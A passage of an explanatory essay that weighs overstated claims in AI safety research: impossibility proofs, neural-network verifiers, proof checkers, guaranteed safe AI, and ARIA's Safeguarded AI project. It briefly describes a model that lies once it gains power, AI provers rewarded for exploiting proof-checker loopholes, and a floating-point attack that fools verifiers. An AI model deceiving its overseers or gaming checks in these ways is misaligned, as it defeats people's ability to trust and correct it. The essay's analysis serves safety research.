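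The difficulty comes entirely from the second half of the statement. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that a string has very high complexity. But in the corollary and the abstract, Hasan wrongly concludes that no fixed verifier can certify *compliance* for all complex cases. Suppose a car's policy requires the output "brake", and *x* includes a detailed camera image. The image may be extremely complex, but a verifier only has to check the output. One simple program can certify every compliant case, even though nobody can prove how complex the images are.

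Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output. But the paper already defines verification as checking such a proof. If the corollary were true, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

### "Proved impossible" in 2026

Other 2026 headlines make similar claims. RBC-Ukraine's *AI uprising inevitable?* (2026) cites a paper in the journal PNAS Nexus as showing that full control of superintelligence is "logically impossible". ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* also starts from the halting problem, though its full headline adds that this "Might Be Fine". InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence") correctly states that no *universal* algorithm can check what other programs do, but then omits that condition and concludes that no AI could ever fully check another AI.

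A Russian-language article from October is headlined *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been mathematically proven"). It credits a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* without naming its authors or date. The study may be Rice's paper on his theorem, which that journal published in 1953. The article illustrates the "colossal" computing power that safety checks need with six settings of ten options each, but a laptop could list all million combinations in about a second.

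Sometimes a researcher makes the broad claim directly to the public. In a Scientific American essay, one argues that tests can never reliably show how a language model would behave if it had power over humanity, "as the proof in my paper shows". The essay compares a model that always tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power on 1 January 2026 and then lies. No test of their behaviour before that date could tell them apart, but tests also can't rule out that a bridge will collapse on a certain date. Engineers trust a bridge because they also know how it is built, and someone who could read the second model's program would find the date in it.

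Reporters can keep the scope of a result without making it dull. *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?") (Antipov, 2026) has a headline about tasks that AI will never solve, but Antipov explains that the proof concerns one method of predicting complicated systems, such as ocean currents, from data, and does not show why chatbots hallucinate. A University of Cambridge article on the limits of neural networks also keeps the scope by quoting the mathematician Matthew Colbrook, who says that AI algorithms "can't exist for certain problems".

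An abstract can clarify the scope of a broad title. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe their model in the second sentence of the abstract, as a game in which an AI gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can use. They prove that helping the defender while the advice stays public involves a tradeoff.

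## Verified neural networks and machine-checked proofs

Researchers can prove things about particular programs despite the halting problem. Trained neural networks are convenient candidates because most carry out a fixed series of calculations and then stop. To *verify* a network, researchers choose a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A program called a solver or verifier then either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a *counterexample*, an input in the set for which the property fails.

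Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between 0 and 2 and outputs

max(0, *x*) − 2 × max(0, *x* − 1).

The function max(0, ·), called a *ReLU*, is a standard building block of neural networks. Suppose a network takes an input *x* ≥ 0 and outputs ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test each one, but two cases cover them all. If *x* is at most 1, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is *x*. If *x* is larger, the output is *x* − 2(*x* − 1) = 2 − *x*, which is less than 1. If the limit were 0.9, the same algebra would lead to a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.95.

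### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so the hardest instances probably take exponential time. Their solver avoids most of the cases in practice. It temporarily lets some ReLUs have outputs that don't match their inputs, repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough.

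The Reluplex paper tests its solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's 45 networks have 300 ReLUs each, and together they replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is straight ahead. One property of a single network took 50 hours to prove.

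Two of the ten properties failed. The first required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The second failure was a real error in which a network's advice differed from the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. In both cases the solver produced a counterexample, and people who knew the system had to work out whether the network or the property was wrong.

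In the abstract, Katz and colleagues accurately call the system a prototype and say it can prove properties of networks "an order of magnitude larger" than earlier methods could handle. None of the ten properties states that the aircraft don't collide, and Katz and colleagues leave that to future work. But someone who heard that researchers had verified a collision-avoidance network would probably assume they had proved that it prevents collisions.

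### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 30 sets. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

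The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of about two minutes each.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
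| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Since 2017, verification has progressed from ACAS Xu networks to VGG16, which has about ten thousand times as many parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 questions concern small changes to individual photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, use more complicated operations than ReLUs. The transformers in the competition were harder to verify than VGG16, even though their designers had made them unusually small and simple. This was partly because the designers had also removed the easiest questions. No network in the competition was close to the size of a modern chatbot, so plans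 to verify whole AI systems need much more than these tools.

The sentence classifiers show that a verified property can be much narrower than the goal behind it. Their designers cite a European law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A language model turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space. For a question such as "are you a robot?", the designers draw the smallest box that contains the points for several rewordings, and the verifier checks whether a small network labels every point in the box correctly. The check does not cover the language model, and a new wording could land outside the box. Even so, the network mislabeled at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

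### How small a "robust" change can be

Many of the competition's questions are about *local robustness*, which means that a network gives an image the same label after any change within a set limit. Researchers summarise the results as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which a verifier proves it robust. Ladner and colleagues list a network that labels 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent when every colour value can change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

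In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee that works for networks of any size, because it doesn't require any analysis of their internal structure. Their method, *randomized smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the top label with probability at least *p*_A and any other label with probability at most *p*_B, then no change smaller than

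*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.84 and *p*_B is 0.16, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1 and −1, so *R* is about 0.5. In practice, researchers estimate the probabilities from samples, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

*R* is an *ℓ2 distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in an image's colour values, with each value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change with an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013. That is about a third of one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255.

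Brightening the whole image by one level, a change nobody would notice, gives a distance of about 1.5, three times the certified radius. The radius does allow a large change in one place, such as moving one colour value of one pixel across half its range. The guarantee therefore covers changes that are extremely faint or confined to a small part of the image.

In everyday language, a robust camera system copes with rain, glare, stickers and unusual angles, all of which would normally change an image by far more than 0.5. A certificate also shows only that the label stays the same, so a network can be certifiably robust and still give the wrong label. In their abstract, Cohen and colleagues were careful to give the type of distance and the radius of 0.5 alongside a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, a reader has to do the arithmetic to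 find out how small 0.5 is.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore get slightly different outputs if they add numbers in different orders.

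Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to defeat a verifier called MIPVerify:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it as robust.
2. They used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the label.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the resulting image until rounding errors altered the label.

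The attack produced a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. It worked on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers also showed that someone who can choose a network's design and weights can fool CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 winner.

The demonstrated failures needed images placed almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, so rounding will rarely invalidate a certificate by accident. But people want robustness certificates largely as a defence against attackers, who can search for such images. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2017 that their precautions against rounding errors did not guarantee correct answers.

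Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers allow for the worst possible rounding error, or that developers use networks whose arithmetic avoids the problem. So far, the response has been partial. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it handles rounding correctly on ordinary processors, but don't say this about the graphics processors it uses for large networks. The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke the input limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. They now require counterexamples to satisfy the limits exactly, and run each one through a fixed version of the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this version also rounds, so it can't settle the closest cases for every computer.

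Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner had one such penalty, and an unfinished tool had 955 because of a last-minute bug.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running it, but they have no similar check for the answer "the property holds". On the small transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could settle only 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Its 200 answers may be correct, but they can't be confirmed from the results, and ACT had lost points ten times on other problems. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

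### What a proof checker settles

A *proof checker* is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, which is useful now that AI writes many of them. A person can rely on a small piece of checking software without having to follow thousands of lines of unreadable argument.

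Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, is a verifier that two researchers built in two months using an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 questions in the main track without a penalty. That is excellent evidence that it works, but its code has no proof of correctness, so users still have to trust it.

A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from the definitions, but not that the statement captures what people wanted. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list and prove that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out, but if the theorem covers only runs that finish, a program that loops forever still satisfies it. Such gaps are much harder to spot in a specification for a web browser or a bank's payment system than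 in one for sorting.

The program in the proof may also differ from the one people use. Most software is written in languages such as Python, so someone has to translate it before proving anything about it in Lean. If the original is too complicated, an AI may prove something about a simpler version, and the bugs may be in the parts it left out. Engineers can compare the outputs of both versions on many inputs, but the proof was supposed to replace that kind of testing.

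Even a faithful translation depends on assumptions about the compiler, the processor and the memory. For instance, attackers can flip bits in some memory chips by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, and a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover this attack. Including more of the machine in the theorem lengthens the statement that people have to check for mistakes.

Proof checkers can have faults too. The developers of Agda, another proof checker, have a label for reports that it accepted a proof of "false", from which anyone could prove anything. By early 2026 they had closed 74 of these reports and had 9 open. Some systems also let users add their own assumptions or switch off part of the checking. People who write proofs by hand rarely abuse this, but training an AI to get its proofs accepted also rewards it for finding such loopholes. Lean now has a stricter tool for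 checking proofs from untrusted sources. Careful users also write the main statement themselves and check which assumptions each proof uses.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, shows both the limits and the value of such proofs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and several other compilers on randomly generated programs. In one case CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was valid, but the formal description of the processor left out the size limit. The researchers also found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But in the verified parts, after about six years of computer time, they found none of the optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler.

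### The 4/δ bound

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) study systems in which a language model writes code and a verifier checks it. In the abstract, they call their theorem "the first formal framework with provable guarantees for termination in multi-stage verification pipelines", promise a "precise latency bound" and report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed the bound.

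The model has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, and giving the result to a solver. Every attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, whatever happened before, and after a failure the system tries the same stage again. If a stage takes *m* attempts on average, then *m* = 1 + (1 − δ)*m*, so *m* = 1/δ, and all four stages take 4/δ attempts on average. By the same calculation, rolling a die until it has landed on six four times takes 24 rolls on average.

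This part is correct, but elsewhere in the paper Dantas and colleagues describe 4/δ, which is an average, as "a hard limit on computational costs". If δ is 0.5, the average is 8 attempts, and the probability of needing more than 8 is 93/256, or about 36 per cent. The formula would give an upper bound on the average, rather than the exact average, if the stages had different success rates and δ were the lowest.

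Another part of the theorem is false. Dantas and colleagues state that the probability of needing more than *k* attempts is at most α(1 − δ)*ᵏ* for some constant α. With δ = 0.5, their definition makes α at most 8 under the usual matrix norms, so the bound for *k* = 8 is at most about 3 per cent. The true probability is 36 per cent. A larger α would still fail for large enough *k*, because with four stages the true probability falls more slowly than (1 − δ)*ᵏ*. A proof checker would have caught this mistake in a formula they recommend for setting time limits in safety-critical systems.

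In each trial, a computer drew four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up, without running a language model or a verifier. All 90,000 trials took about a tenth of a second. The averages had to come out close to 4/δ, but according to the abstract they confirm that the bound "accurately mirrors system behavior". Dantas and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that tests with real language models are future work.

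Such tests would probably give different results. Dantas and colleagues support their choice of δ with published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, but these mostly measure the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt, not its chance of solving a given task on each retry. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others has a first-attempt rate of 0.5, but half of its runs never finish. If the code from the first stage is wrong, retrying the last stage cannot prove it correct, and the model cannot return to the first stage.

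## Guaranteed safe AI: the name, the definition and the evidence

Verifiers can prove that a small network gives the right answer for every input in a box. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to prove a much larger claim, that a very capable AI system will not harm people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that people should build powerful AI only in forms that provably obey human requirements. A year later they joined fifteen other researchers, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which gave the approach its name and a definition.

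Both papers set out research programmes, and neither proves that any AI system is safe, so there is no theorem to compare with the abstracts. But "provably", "guaranteed" and "only path" are still promises, and the papers are specific enough to show what fulfilling them would require.

### "The only path"

*Provably safe systems* is subtitled "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". Tegmark and Omohundro's plan doesn't restrict what an AI may discover, but important hardware runs only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification. They expect most of these programs to be ordinary software rather than neural networks, with other AI systems translating what the networks have learned into code. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a simple program can check it. One checker they cite has only 300 lines of Python.

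The abstract of "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" calls its approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". That is nearly true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. The subtitle leaves out "guarantees" and so implies that people cannot control an AI at all without a proof. The body says the approach is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, and later that it "may be" the only guaranteed solution. The paper also calls itself a manifesto, which is a fair description.

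Tegmark and Omohundro base the stronger claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. They note that computers have finitely many states and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This argument is right for a computer whose every rule appears in the axioms, but not when the axioms are incomplete. If the axioms describe a building but not the lock on its door, nobody can prove from them that burglars will stay out, even if the door is locked. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, especially for software under attack, but it does not show that every system without a proof will fail.

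### What counts as guaranteed

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which guarantees that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*.

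Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an *asymptotic* guarantee, meaning an estimate that approaches a correct bound as the computer runs longer. That estimate could still be too low at any particular moment.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

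| Part | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
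| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: an estimate with an asymptotic guarantee | 10: a proven bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 world model would be flawless, but it would only apply to a simulator nobody understands.

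The abstract includes the important qualification "relative to the world model" and calls the work a position paper. However, the paper argues in its abstract for "the necessity of this approach" and the inadequacy of the main alternatives, then concedes in its discussion section that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to such guarantees and recommends combining it with testing. The name is a bigger problem, because "guaranteed safe" describes the AI, whereas the guarantee in the definition covers only a statement about a model. An accurate but much less appealing name would have been "AI with safety bounds relative to a model".

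### One in a billion or one in a hundred

Suppose a proof shows that a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some disaster, provided that the world model is right. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something relevant. If *q* is the chance of disaster when it does, the overall chance is at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × *q*.

The proof gives no information about *q*, the chance that an omission leads to disaster, which could be as high as 1. So the upper limit on the overall risk is about 1 per cent, ten million times the figure in the proof. The true risk may be much lower, but showing this takes separate evidence. Evidence that only one omission in ten would lead to disaster, for example, would lower the limit to 0.1 per cent. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would lower the 1 per cent limit by about one part in ten million, while halving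 the chance of an omission would halve it.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With an ε of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000.

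They reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This works for alternatives somebody has thought of. A list of possible diseases can give each one a probability, but it is hard to say how much probability to set aside for diseases nobody has discovered.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated dangerous plans. But such an AI needs to understand only one route to disaster, while a safety model has to cover all of them.

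### From a wish to the world

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. In the storeroom, the property might be that the robot never injures anyone. The specification is that its arm stops when a sensor reports a person within a metre, and the implementation is the code that stops it. In reality, the sensor might be covered in dust. A proof that the code meets the specification does not show that the specification captures the property, or that the implementation will work as expected in reality. Hatfield-Dodds objects that adding a world model does not solve this problem, saying "you've just moved it around a bit".

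Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified software for the rover, proving that certain bugs were absent from the program. They did not prove that the rover would land safely or that every transistor in its computer would work.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model need not be exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, engineers can prove things from it without predicting the exact temperature or knowing every detail of the starting conditions.

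This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for complete data, and engineers already use such margins. But the evidence that the temperature will stay below 50 still has to come from outside the proof. A wider margin is more likely to hold, but a proof that relies on it establishes less. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot whose designers approximated the rubber of the bat with three extra springs in a simulation. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that it has no certified limit on its error. The example is therefore evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that they can support guarantees.

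The difficulty is greatest with people. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider. For a car near a pedestrian, the set can be small, because there is a limit to how fast people can run. For a chatbot, it would have to include misreading an answer or using it to hurt somebody. The verifier would have to consider all of these behaviours to be sound, but then it could hardly approve any answer.

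### Proving that DNA is safe

Tegmark and Omohundro write that in their proposed world "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety", and that AI systems would make only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said this was asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that precisely predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating it inside a complete human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

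Omohundro replied in a comment that he and Tegmark had assumed a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and a machine would provably make nothing else. He said they had not proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Using a list is far more practical than such a test, but it changes the claim, because the proof would show that a sequence is on the list, and its safety would depend on the board's judgement. The board would have to consider whether someone could join several permitted fragments into a dangerous sequence, and biologists who wanted something new would have to wait for approval.

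The critics' reading of the 2023 paper was reasonable, since the passage about DNA mentions no list. But Dickson asked too much by treating whole-body simulation as the only useful option. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which requires a list of known dangers rather than a simulated body. Elsewhere, though, they describe an AI that could verify whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence is below a set bound, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that version.

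Omohundro also argued that physics already has a complete set of laws for everyday conditions, and that researchers are beginning to write the equations of chemistry in Lean. Another commenter answered that nobody could use quantum field theory to work out in detail how water freezes without looking at real ice. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

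### Zero risk, monitors and gatekeepers

At least one criticism of the 2024 paper was unfair. Dickson wrote that supporters of the approach mostly hoped for proofs of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, pointed out that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so a small failure rate can be acceptable. Dickson's description fits the 2023 paper better, since Tegmark and Omohundro write there that hardware can make it "provably physically impossible" for a system to break its contract.

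Ammann's other main reply is that engineers can monitor a system after deployment and have a simpler backup controller take over if observations stop matching the world model. This protects against the 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If the monitor caught nine out of ten relevant omissions in time, the overall figure in the example would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Another reader favoured monitoring but objected that anyone who trusted the guarantee would have no use for monitoring. The objection to the word "guarantee" is sound, since engineers would be adding the monitor because the guarantee might not hold.

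Monitoring also makes the proof easier. Engineers can prove that the backup could still rescue the system for the next few moments, instead of proving that the main controller is safe for years. This suits a power grid, where an operator can see trouble coming and has a safe state to return to. It helps much less with an AI that publishes a persuasive lie or a recipe for a poison, because the harm may come months later and nobody can take the text back.

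Hatfield-Dodds had also argued that large networks are too complicated to verify. Omohundro agreed that verifying systems such as transformers directly probably isn't practical. He said this was why he and Tegmark had focused on gatekeepers, which let an action through only if the AI supplies a valid proof. With a gatekeeper, nobody has to understand the network, but someone still has to specify what counts as a harmless action.

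A commenter on Dickson's essay explained why that is hard even for software. Programmers can hope to prove that a program withstands attacks because they can describe the program completely. To prove that it never harms other systems, they would also need a description of every server it might reach, since a series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. When asked about his aims in the same discussion, Omohundro said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which is a valuable goal but much narrower than controllable AGI.

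Ammann's most persuasive point is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and guaranteed safe AI at least requires people to write them down. Testing a chatbot, for example, assumes that the tests resemble its later use, and testers often don't state this assumption. The point justifies funding the research, which is all Ammann claims to defend, but it doesn't justify the word "guaranteed".

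### A theorem about a cautious committee

One paper in the programme does contain theorems. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a filter that blocks an action if its chance of causing harm may be too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right, though no one knows which. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe, but a single member with an implausible theory could then block every action, so the filter ignores theories that fit the data too poorly.

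Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which observations update to a *posterior* probability. The theorems assume that the true theory is on a finite or countable list and has a prior above zero. The first bound also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After enough observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the estimate of a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee has started to apply.

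The stronger theorem drops the independence assumption and holds at every step. The filter ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of the chance of harm among the kept theories is never below the true chance.

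Suppose three theories start out equally likely, and the data then change their probabilities as follows:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

For 95 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With α = 0.016, the filter keeps A and B but drops C, so the bound is 2 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance that it fails at some point. For 99.9 per cent confidence, α has to be below about 0.0003. The filter must then keep C, and the bound rises to 90 per cent. In this example, an operator can't have both a low bound and high confidence in it.

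A simpler theorem in the paper does not require choosing α, but its bound divides the largest product of posterior and predicted harm by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, this gives 0.009 × 60, or 54 per cent. If the true theory's prior were one in a million and the rest of the table were unchanged, the bound would be 180,000, which is vacuous. Bengio and colleagues note that this bound can be much larger than 1.

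A list rich enough to include the truth about the whole world would probably give it a tiny prior. Nobody would know how tiny, so nobody would know how small to make α. The theorem applies only if the list includes the truth, so it doesn't account for the 1 per cent chance of an omission in the earlier example. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an open problem and hope that future bounds will not need a single theory that is right about everything.

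They tested the filters on a simulated machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward is too high. The true reward rule was one of 1,024 candidates, all treated as equally likely at first. With a small α, the filter prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of the riskier actions. With intermediate values, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging the theories' predictions.

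Bengio and colleagues pose their title as a question, and their abstract does not claim that the answer is yes. It describes a guarantee that applies in every context as a "long-term goal" and ends with the open problems that stand between the results and "practical AI guardrails". They could have added that the whole result depends on the true theory being on the list. Otherwise the abstract claims no more than the theorems prove.

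### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest practical test of the programme is in Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into a project that Dalrymple set up. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described the project's aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams began work in April 2025 on quantitative guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

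ARIA has since changed direction twice. It first cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the project. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, saying that fast progress had falsified its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

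Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in the *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has "become less likely", and that the aim is now to make society more resilient by verifying software and other systems much faster and at much greater scale. The project ends in 2027.

According to its current *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by December 2026. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. One earlier team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA describes tools and applications in development, but no AI system operating in the physical world under a quantitative safety guarantee. This is not yet evidence that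 the original plan can work, though with a year left it is not a failure either.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon make proofs much easier to find, and on this point the optimists were right. It is now realistic to verify far more software than people could by hand. There was already good evidence that such proofs are worth having. In an American military research programme, software with verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* treats it as an open question whether AI can extend this to ordinary commercial software, and announces funding for teams to find out in eight-week sprints.

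Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with modelling the world and specifying harm. So far, ARIA's choices fit that prediction. It has moved towards software, where the world model is simplest and specifications are easiest to write. ARIA (2026) says formal methods produce proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification", which is a much weaker claim than "guaranteed safe" and one that engineers can deliver.

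Ammann's 2026 thesis also lists a problem Dickson had raised among the questions that still need work, which is how an outsider can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check with great care. Hatfield-Dodds had made much the same point in saying that the problem had only moved.

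## How overstated summaries affect readers: the experiments

A name such as "guaranteed safe AI" misleads people only if it changes what they believe. Most experiments on this question come from medicine, where researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results show. Even there, only two of the 35 reports on spin covered by the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* examined its effect on readers.

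### Abstracts, news stories and titles

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues ran one of these studies, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They chose 30 abstracts whose conclusions made a cancer treatment sound useful, although its trial had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main measure. They then rewrote each abstract without the spin. In one, they changed the conclusion that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator to "was not more effective". Both versions gave the same figures for the main result.

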